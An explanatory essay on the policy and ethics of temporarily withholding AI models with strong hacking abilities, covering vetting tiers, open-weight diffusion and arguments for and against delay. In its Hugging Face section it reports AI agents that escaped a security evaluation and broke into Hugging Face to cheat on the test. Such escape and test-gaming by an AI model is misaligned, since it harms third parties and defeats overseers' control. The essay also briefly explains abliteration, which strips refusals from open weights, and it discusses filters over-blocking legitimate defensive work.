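# Temporary restriction of AI capabilities that others will soon match

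## What is withheld, from whom, and how it spreads

A capability restriction is any measure that keeps a working AI capability from the general public. The clearest recent cases concern computer security, where the skill used to find flaws in a program so that its owner can repair them also helps to write exploits, code that uses those flaws to break in. On 7 April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at both, and gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to secure software. By June Anthropic was forecasting, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on some exploit tests, and about two weeks later made it available for anyone to download.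 For the skills measured by those tests, the public's exclusion had lasted less than five months. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether, and on what terms, a developer may withhold a capability from people it expects to get it elsewhere so soon.

### Forms of restriction

The bluntest restriction is not to release the model at all. In August 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6 Astra from the public even though the model already worked. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the model's protections.

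A developer can instead admit vetted users, people or organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. An individual who applies to Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme, must be at least 18, hold a paid account, verify their identity and register a physical security key, and OpenAI warns that meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval. An organisation may have to describe its security capabilities and the defensive work it plans to do. After admitting users, Anthropic by default keeps data from the use of its restricted models for 30 days so that it can look for misuse, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

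A developer can also release the model to everyone and block certain requests. Developers usually train the model to refuse, run classifiers (separate programs that scan the traffic and stop what looks dangerous), and review the records afterwards to find abusers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, its classifiers passed flagged requests to an older and weaker model, and users saw a notice of the switch. Anthropic said that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions were affected on average and conceded that some harmless requests would be flagged, as Engadget reported in *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* (2026).

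A developer can apply both vetting and blocking to the same model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also launched Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders, and described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The public could therefore use the model, but not all of its capabilities.

### Closed and open-weight models

Vetting and blocking work only while the model is closed, meaning it runs only on its provider's systems. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The provider of a closed model keeps the file and sells answers, so it can see requests as they arrive, tighten filters quickly, and close accounts.

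An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Z.ai published GLM-5.3, a model of 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence, which lets people use, alter and redistribute it with almost no conditions. The only safeguards that come with the download are the refusals trained into the weights, because the classifiers and usage records stay on the developer's servers. Anyone who has the weights can weaken those refusals. A common technique, abliteration, finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and removes it from the weights. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that several developers published versions of GLM-5.3 modified to remove restrictions within days of the launch.

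Developers cannot take back model weights they have released publicly. If a developer deletes the original file, downloaded copies still work, and there is no register of who has them. Access to a closed model can be withdrawn because the public doesn't hold its weights. In the summer of 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive suspending all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable. When the government relented, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.

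### How a capability spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to competitors, open-weight models and ordinary users. Much of it is independent development, since many laboratories work on the same problems with similar methods. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is an example. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training, the further training that follows a model's first long pass over text. During post-training, the company wrote, cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Only the pace can have been a surprise, since Z.ai had set out to improve this capability. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the company let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments.

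A laboratory can also learn from a rival's product through distillation, in which it sends the rival's stronger model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. This requires an account and some money, but not access to the weights. SC Media, a security trade publication, lists distillation among the reasons why limits on one company or model may lose their effect, along with a newer method, combining several models. The Japanese company Sakana AI sells a system, Fugu Ultra, that divides work among models and switches to another when one becomes restricted. Sakana advertises it as a way to get frontier capability without the risk of export controls.

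Someone who stole a closed model's weights could use the model much as if it were open. Developers worry about this. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions stricter isolation of its systems and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights. Unauthorised use of a model on the provider's own servers is less serious, because the provider can end it. VKTR, a trade site, ran a headline saying that an unauthorised group had reportedly accessed Anthropic's "most dangerous" AI days after its launch.

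Vetted users could also lend or sell their access. OpenAI therefore bars Daybreak users from reselling access, relaying it to others or building it into products for outside customers. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, it also accepts requests only from approved network addresses.

Finally, the cost of any given ability falls. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that although each new leading system costs more to train than the last, the cost of reproducing a given level of performance drops steeply once some system has reached it. Often only a couple of years later, a high-end gaming chip can do a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster. Better surrounding software also helps. Drew Dennison of Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools and so has an interest in the point, told SC Media that a cheap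 model run ten times can beat an expensive one run once.

Toner uses these trends to distinguish two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the best system at any given time, whatever that system can do. Building it takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, so relatively few organisations can do it, and a government can hope to keep track of them. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid. The price of reaching that level falls every year, so the number of people who can reach it keeps growing. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil would be enough and anyone with a large enough plot of land would come under scrutiny.

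Misuse in cybersecurity is one of the fixed-capability targets. An attacker who wants a working exploit for a particular browser needs only a model good enough to write that exploit, even if better models exist.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected organisations access to it. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) dates both to 7 April and notes that Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release. The programme began with nearly 50 partners. *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* (Engadget) lists Apple, Amazon, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and NVIDIA among them. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits towards the cost of scanning.

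On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in fields that the original group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It acknowledged that this fell far short of the need, since hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably require the most advanced tools. Anthropic said it wanted to put Mythos-level capabilities on general release but lacked safeguards that were both strong and precise enough, and that to its knowledge no developer yet had them.

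A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. It said it had tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively so it could release the model quickly. The export-control suspension followed, and SC Media reports that the government lifted it after additional safeguards were added. Meanwhile, on 16 June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. The date comes from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

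Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and at first offered it only as a hosted service to subscribers of its coding plan, SiliconANGLE reported. Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its controls before releasing the weights. During that time, it planned to reserve the most sensitive security functions for selected partners and verified users, through a program it called "trusted access," according to KrASIA. It then published the weights. The article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary arrangement with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai could enforce a limit to verified users only on the hosted version.

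Anthropic was also widening access in the same weeks. On 21 August, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a code-scanning product, and announced a $35 million fund for open-source software. In September it replaced both June models with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are again two versions of one underlying model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as generally available and Mythos 5.1 as available only through trusted-access programmes.

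CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. According to Kumari, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then and put it about four months behind the US frontier, including models open only to vetted users. In its own tests, published by 1 October, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 performed comparably to Mythos Preview on some exploit-development tasks. This is parity only in the limited sense that an unrestricted model does a specified task about as well as the restricted one. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and advocates controlled access, so it had a stake in the finding, though it reported that its results broadly matched CAISI's.

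### GPT-6 Astra and the terms of access since October

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement in a different way. On 10 August, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red. On 1 September it announced that Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive this designation. A model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

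OpenAI nonetheless put Astra on general release. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that organisations in Daybreak would get it first, from 3 September, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow within days. OpenAI withheld some capabilities from the public version, which would review code for security but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI kept advanced security work for a small group of testers and promised access to Daybreak Blue users next.

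On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security teams reduced safeguards on less capable models. It created three tiers and moved existing Glasswing members into the top one. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describe the tiers. The table compares them with OpenAI's terms at the end of November.

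| Tier | Who can get in | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Incident investigation, malware analysis, validation of vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only | Defensive work plus authorised simulated attacks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | A small group, vetted together with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with the fewest blocks |
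| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models; mostly standard safeguards on Astra |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations, with rare exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on Astra; GPT-6 Cyber after a separate approval |

Some blocks remain even for vetted users. Anthropic, for instance, still stops members of its Red Team tier from deploying ransomware.

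The October structure was still in place at the end of November, but with newer models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again as one model with two levels of safeguards (Digital Matters, *Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Vetted life scientists can now apply for Mythos through a separate verification programme. On 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to approved US government security teams on a cloud service cleared for work under arms-export rules (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). The restricted model is now three versions beyond April's Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic compared with GLM-5.3.

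OpenAI has only partly made the promised extension to Daybreak Blue. Earlier in November, it still reserved reduced refusals on Astra for Red customers. By the end of the month, Blue users could get them too, but only if their organisation already had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red in every case.

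## The case for delay: time to prepare defences

Most people who defend a short restriction accept that it cannot last. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, Anthropic predicted that skills like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, perhaps to developers with no commitment to deploying them safely, and gave this as its reason to hurry. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and anyone else with a comparable model could have found them too. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was 16 years old and lay in FFmpeg, a video component used in many other programs, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

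Anthropic's red team, the staff who probe its models for dangerous abilities, expects such models to favour defenders in the long run, because defenders can use them to remove bugs before new code ships. In the short run, attackers could have the advantage if developers release the models carelessly. The restriction is meant to cover this early period, while the world still runs on old code full of undiscovered vulnerabilities.

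Anthropic will charge its partners for access to the model once their free credits run out, so it is hardly a neutral judge of who should have it. But the argument for delay doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. Toner, who is sceptical of most attempts to control the spread of AI, makes the same argument in general terms.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner mostly accepts the argument that AI is improving at coding and science, that those skills could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or build a bioweapon, that some people would certainly try, and that nobody can reliably stop them today. But she disagrees with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who conclude that governments must keep models with these skills from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards.

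Her reason is that any given AI capability gets cheaper over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which by one estimate cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Permanently denying access to a capability would therefore need controls that grow more invasive and less effective every year.

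Many supporters of open models think the argument can stop there, but Toner replies that the danger remains. If a capability is going to spread, there is a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do but attackers can't yet do it. She calls this period the adaptation buffer. It begins when someone can clearly forecast the capability and ends when the capability is widely available.

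There are two ways to lengthen the buffer, the time available to prepare defences before a dangerous capability spreads. Developers can delay its end with modest friction, such as keeping a new model private at first, so that open equivalents follow months or years later. Toner supports this much nonproliferation. Forecasters can make the buffer start earlier by anticipating the capability sooner, which doesn't require anyone to lose access to anything. AI companies now run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, and these can give warning before the capability fully arrives. Toner judged that the buffer for known pathogens had already started when she wrote, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices to create them.

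She cares more about how people use the buffer than about its length, and much of what she proposes involves no AI. Governments could train infrastructure operators for the coming attacks and plan how an economy would recover from a large one. Software firms could build the skills of the best models into widely used security products before attackers have those skills. Against biological attack, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

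Toner also says that the strategy may fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil, she thinks our chances are poor. Defences might not be ready in time even for a single threat, for example if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, or if infrastructure operators could not change their practices quickly enough. She proposes the buffer as a response to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

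Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when questioned, want open releases delayed by a year or two. But in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. That is enough time to repair a good deal of software, but very little time to retrain staff at a country's water utilities.

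### What to do with the time

To sort possible preparations, Bernardi and colleagues break the route from an AI system to a disaster into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm has wider consequences. Capability restrictions act on the spread. Adaptation, as Bernardi and colleagues define it, takes the capability's development and spread as given and acts on the last three steps.

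Their example is spear phishing, in which a criminal poses as someone trustworthy in a message to a particular person to trick them into giving up access. Suppose the criminal uses a model to write such messages to employees of an arms manufacturer, gets into its systems, and sells what he finds to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses.

The company can try to *avoid* the attempt by making employees' names and contact details hard to find, and the state can threaten credible punishment. If the messages go out anyway, the company can *defend* itself by training employees to recognise them, installing software that flags them, and letting only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. If the thief still gets the files, a *remedy* can limit the harm. False documents planted among the real ones make the stolen files less useful,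 and the government can reduce the incentives for engineers who know the unwritten parts of the design to work for the buyer.

These measures all help whichever model the criminal used, but they take time to set up. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend that developers release their leading systems in stages, to give everyone else longer to adapt. They also note that adaptation can be slow, as when societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Project Glasswing works mostly at the defence step, by finding and fixing flaws. Remedy would include a hospital's backup power or a practised plan for restarting a grid, which a software scanner cannot supply.

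Preparation also changes what is safe to release. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the same capability can fall above or below the threshold of acceptable risk, depending on how much harm society can absorb at the time. So a developer could withhold a model in April and release the same model in December, when society is better prepared, without contradicting itself. The framework adds that open release can itself strengthen society, because it gives defenders direct access to the weights. Delay can therefore hold back some of the preparation it is meant to allow, which makes it important which defenders get early access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the present as a narrow window for preparing while threats are still limited, and says preparation should reinforce controls on the models themselves, never replace them.

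### Who gets the capability first

Policy researchers use the term "differential access" to mean shaping access to AI so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The most developed version of this strategy has three options, and the developer chooses among them mainly by how dangerous the capability is.

For lower-risk capabilities, the advice is *Promote Access*, which means opening the model to users and actively encouraging defenders to use it, with subsidies if necessary. The same advice can hold for a stronger model once open models match or exceed it, because the aim is then for as many defenders as possible to use it.

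*Manage Access* suits the middle of the range. Makers of operating systems and large security firms might get the model with almost no blocks, smaller vendors and independent researchers might get a partly restricted version, and everyone else might get the model with its ordinary safeguards. The developer adjusts these tiers as capabilities change and defenders repair their systems.

*Deny by Default* is for extreme cases, such as a system that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state, or one that exploits flaws so quickly that the usual process of reporting and fixing them breaks down. Even then, the advice is still to give a few chosen defenders access, because if nobody outside the laboratory has worked with the capability, nobody will be prepared when a hostile state builds or steals it. Mythos Preview came close to *Deny by Default* in April, while Anthropic's October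 tiers are a clear case of managed access.

Defenders are chosen by how much depends on them and how well they can use the tool safely. Operating-system makers and cloud providers come first because they rate highly on both. Power and water companies are just as critical but often run decades-old equipment on isolated networks, with few staff who know AI. The recommendation is to help them through the equipment makers and security contractors who already serve them, since one such contractor may protect hundreds of customers. Independent security researchers can use the tools quickly, but they are numerous and hard to monitor, so they would be among the first to lose access if the model became more dangerous.

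### What legitimate users lose

Every restriction also stops people who would have done something useful. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as a product:

**harm prevented ÷ benefit lost = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio**

The Value Ratio divides the total harm of all misuse by the total benefit of all legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio divides the share of the harm that the restriction removes by the share of the benefit that it removes. (One sentence in their paper has this second ratio upside down, but their equation and their preference for a high value both require it this way up.)

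In a hypothetical example, a model receives 1,000 requests, 10 of them from attackers. Each legitimate request does one unit of good and each attack does 99 units of harm, so total benefit and total harm are both 990 units. Withholding the model from everyone prevents 990 units of harm and loses 990 units of benefit, a Value Ratio of 1, so there is no net gain. Vetting that keeps out every attacker but admits only the users who account for half the benefit prevents 990 of harm and loses 495 of benefit, a ratio of 2. A filter that stops 80 per cent of attacks and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of legitimate requests prevents 792 of harm and loses about 50 of benefit, a ratio of 16.

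With these numbers, the filter is the best option. If each attack did ten times the harm, the filter would still have the better ratio, but it would let through 1,980 units of harm, four times the loss vetting causes to the legitimate users it turns away. When the harm is very large, the ratio alone is not enough to decide, so Anderljung and Hazell treat the absolute size of the harm as a separate consideration.

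They think restrictions on capabilities are most likely to be warranted when the possible harm is great, the restriction can spare legitimate users, and later safeguards are not good enough. Otherwise they generally prefer to act later, because more is known by then. Someone who asks how to break into a network may be a criminal or a member of the network's security team, and the developer often can't tell from the question. Vetting users supplies some of the missing context. The condition about later safeguards suits a temporary restriction particularly well, because much of the reason for withholding the capability disappears once the flaws are repaired and the alarms installed.

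Anderljung and Hazell think a restriction can be worthwhile even if some people can get round it, because fewer people will be able to do the harm. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery program that normally penalised toxicity and made it reward toxicity. Within hours, on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built the program from public data and software, so others could do the same. Anderljung and Hazell still favour restricting access to such tools.

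### The moral argument

From these materials one can state the argument for delay as a claim about justice:

1. If a developer gives everyone the capability now, attackers will use it on flaws that nobody has repaired.
2. Selected defenders who get it first can repair many of those flaws before attackers catch up.
3. The repairs protect the people whom the developer excluded as well as those it admitted.
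4. The exclusion is brief, because the capability will soon be available elsewhere.
5. A brief inequality does the excluded no wrong if it leaves them better off than immediate equal access would have.

Therefore a temporary restriction does the excluded no wrong.

On this view the knowledge that others will soon match the capability helps to justify the restriction, since it makes the exclusion short. It also limits what the restriction can achieve. The public's exclusion from the skills of Mythos Preview was easier to bear for lasting less than five months, but the defenders had no longer than that to work in. A restriction brief enough to be harmless may also be too brief to be useful. (Whether brevity excuses an inequality at all is a matter on which theories of equality differ.)

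Even for someone who accepts the moral principle, the case for delay depends on three factual claims. One is that defenders use the time. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) offers some evidence that they do. It finds that firms with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it.

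The case for delay also depends on the developer picking the right defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) says the defensive advantage goes to those who can "access, afford and operate" the most capable systems, and these need not be the organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders in critical sectors, where reliability is essential, find AI tools hard to adopt because there are no standard ways to assure their quality. Attackers can use the tools without that assurance, while a hospital could have access for the whole period and still be unable to use them.

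The third is that the protection reaches the people left out, and here the argument looks weakest. Fixing a shared program helps everyone who installs the update, in any country, but fixing one company's private systems helps that company's customers. Mosk warns that the restricted release makes software security unequal between firms in different countries. Anthropic also described the new capabilities in its announcement as a further reason for the US and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. A software firm in an excluded country might accept that the restriction makes its browser safer, but it has no reason to accept that it benefits from staying behind.

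One objection is that any head start is favouritism, however well it turns out. Apple and Microsoft were already powerful, and a developer then gave them something their smaller competitors could not have. The usual reply is that they received it because of the software they maintain. Security researchers have long worked on the same principle. Someone who finds a flaw in a browser tells its maker first and the public later, and few people regard this as a favour to the maker, because the browser's users are the ones in danger. Some proponents of differential access want AI developers to agree on a similar period, perhaps 90 days, in which large software makers could use a new model to search their own products for flaws. Anthropic's choice of June partners partly fits this reasoning, since it picked them for the damage that an attack on their code could do, and almost none of the people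 such an attack would harm will ever use Mythos.

The reply is convincing when the partner makes an operating system or maintains an open-source library. It is less convincing for JPMorganChase, another launch partner, because securing one bank's systems does little for the customers of a bank that was not invited. The same is true of the security companies on the list, which compete with firms that had to wait. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview was also the best model yet developed on a variety of ordinary programming tasks, so a partner that used it for more than defensive work could gain a commercial lead without making anyone safer. A developer that relies on this reply therefore has to hold its partners to defensive work and admit their competitors as soon as it can vet them.

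## The case for release: exclusion that stops few attackers

Critics of capability restrictions agree with supporters of delay that others will have the capability within months, but see this as a reason for release. If attackers will get the capability anyway, they argue, a restriction mainly keeps it from people who would have used it to protect themselves. The argument combines three claims: that the restriction is largely futile, because the most dangerous attackers have other routes to the capability; that it is perverse, because it weakens small defenders more than capable attackers; and that it is unfair, because people have to bear the risk of a capability they are not allowed to use in their own defence. These claims are independent, so a restriction that stops many attackers might still be unfair to the people it shuts out.

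Most people who make these arguments are defending open-weight models in general. They are not asking Anthropic to publish the weights of Mythos, and some of them think a short lag between closed and open models is good.

### Marginal risk

Whether a restriction is futile depends on how much a release would add to existing dangers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this the marginal risk, defined as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already make possible. If a model only repeats biology that anyone can read on Wikipedia, its marginal risk is low, even if its output looks alarming.

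Their test has six steps. The analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The remaining steps are to give the evidence that open models add to the risk, assess how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most had skipped steps, so those studies could not by themselves show that open models increased the risk.

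Kapoor and colleagues used the automated search for software flaws as an example. Attackers already had fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. Defenders had layered protections and paid outsiders to report bugs. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models, and they expected defenders to benefit from the same models because defenders have better access to their own systems. The test doesn't always favour release. The researchers found clear harm from open models that let people with no special skill make sexual images of a particular person without that person's consent.

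Kapoor and colleagues state that the reassuring result for software flaws assumes defenders will continue to have better access to the best tools than attackers do, and will invest in using them. An open release gives both sides the same model on the same day. Project Glasswing was an attempt to make the assumption true, at least for its partners.

How much a model's release would help attackers also depends on the date. In June 2026 the best open-weight model for security work was GLM-5.2, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it did about as well on short security tasks as a closed model from February. Publishing Mythos Preview in April could therefore have given attackers substantial capabilities they lacked. By September they could download GLM-5.3, so publishing Mythos Preview then would have added little on the exploit tests where the two models performed equally well,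 and an unknown amount elsewhere.

Marginal risk is a less helpful measure when several developers are close together. Each can truthfully report that its release adds little to the previous one, while the series as a whole raises the risk a great deal. (Whether "someone else will do it" excuses any of them is a separate moral question.)

### Attackers with other routes

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the security columnist Uren (2026) calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for everyone having a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer by tightening security across public and private systems, instead of demanding stronger safeguards from a few US companies.

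The futility claim is most convincing for states, which can train their own models. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, grants part of it. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that an authoritarian government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Limits on what the public can buy do nothing about such a model. (Amodei proposes chip controls for that problem.)

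The best reply is that most attackers are not states. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. Researchers at OALABS, who studied his files, found that he often gave the models only vague instructions and left them to find the weaknesses and write the exploits. He was also careless, and edited his CV on a compromised server he was using to launch attacks. An attacker like him will not train or steal a model. He uses commercial ones, and could have used Mythos Preview if Anthropic had put it on sale in April without new safeguards.

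Uren answers that the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a user's own machine. Opportunists therefore already have a model adequate for ordinary break-ins, and restricting the newest one can only delay their access to skills beyond that level. Those skills include finding previously unknown flaws, a task at which Uren reports that open models were still weaker.

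Nathan Lambert, one of the best-known advocates of open models, thought cost would keep many opportunists from using a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview even if it became public. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written for his newsletter Interconnects the week Anthropic announced the model, he guessed that it had about 8 trillion parameters and that running a model that size would take around 100 high-end chips, at about $10,000 a day. He warned readers not to treat these figures as fact. GLM-5.3, which matched Mythos Preview on some exploit tests, has only a twenty-fifth as many parameters as he guessed. Cost is a weaker barrier than it seemed in April, which makes the months before an open equivalent appears more valuable to defenders.

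### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the marginal-risk paper, argue against nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By nonproliferation they mean policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on open weights. Like Toner, they expect such controls to grow harsher as capabilities get cheaper. They also argue that the knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread.

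They also think nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If a country relies on keeping a capability locked up, one leak of model weights can remove its main defence. If thousands of products depend on the same few closed models, a flaw in one model affects every product that uses it, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies have full access to the best models, only their researchers can study them closely.

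Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. For computer security, this includes using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying experts to report flaws in other systems as well as technology companies' products. These proposals overlap heavily with the measures Toner wants taken during the adaptation buffer.

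The two sides disagree less about a case like Mythos Preview than it may seem from their slogans. In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and they call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They mainly object to government restrictions that have to escalate as open models catch up, from export controls to licences to control over what researchers may publish. They point to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the foundation of online banking. The comparison is imperfect, because encryption protects its users even when criminals also have it, whereas a tool that finds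 flaws protects nobody until someone has written and installed the repair.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is difficult in practice because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. They judge the US government's record on all this to be underwhelming. A developer deciding in April whether to release a model had to consider the defences hospitals had at the time, even if better policy could have given them stronger ones.

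### The investigation at Hugging Face

The evidence that restrictions can disarm defenders comes mainly from one incident. In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of its machines, and the agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents were its models, which had reached the internet during a security evaluation and broken into Hugging Face to find information that would let them cheat on the test.

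Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had done, and it first sent the log to leading closed models. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from one committing it. Hugging Face did not name the models, but CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* identifies Claude Opus and Fable among them. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

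Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but its account is careful. The company says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before they need it.

A filter on models that the public could already buy stopped the investigation. Hugging Face did not need the skills of Mythos, and GLM-5.2 was useful because it answered. The case shows that blocking can harm a legitimate user when they most need help, but it does not settle whether Anthropic should have released its strongest model. It also shows that limiting public access gives little protection against the developer's own systems, because the intruding models were running inside OpenAI's evaluation, where no rule about customers applied.

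Vetting could have solved much of the problem. Willison noted when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber that OpenAI had trained the model to be more permissive for defensive security work and offered it through a trusted-access programme. A company registered with such a programme in advance might not have had to look elsewhere. But it would still have had to send stolen credentials and details of an active break-in to another company's servers, and expanding vetting would not change that while the model stays closed.

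### Open models as a balance

Lambert generalises from the needs of defenders like Hugging Face. In April he argued that the world could not keep relying on one private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure. He said strong open models would let outsiders check how dangerous such capabilities were, and might let organisations harden their own software by adapting the models. On 30 October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described open models as "providing balance" between attack and defence. But Lambert also wrote that he was nervous about his earlier judgement, because a wave of critical flaws in widely used software had just led people to speak of a "Black October".

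His argument allows for open models lagging behind closed ones. In April he had called a delay of 6 to 18 months before open models reproduce a capability "a total blessing", because it leaves time to watch what the best systems can do while keeping useful open models available. On that view, a temporary restriction should be followed by an open release, and suppressing that release would be a mistake.

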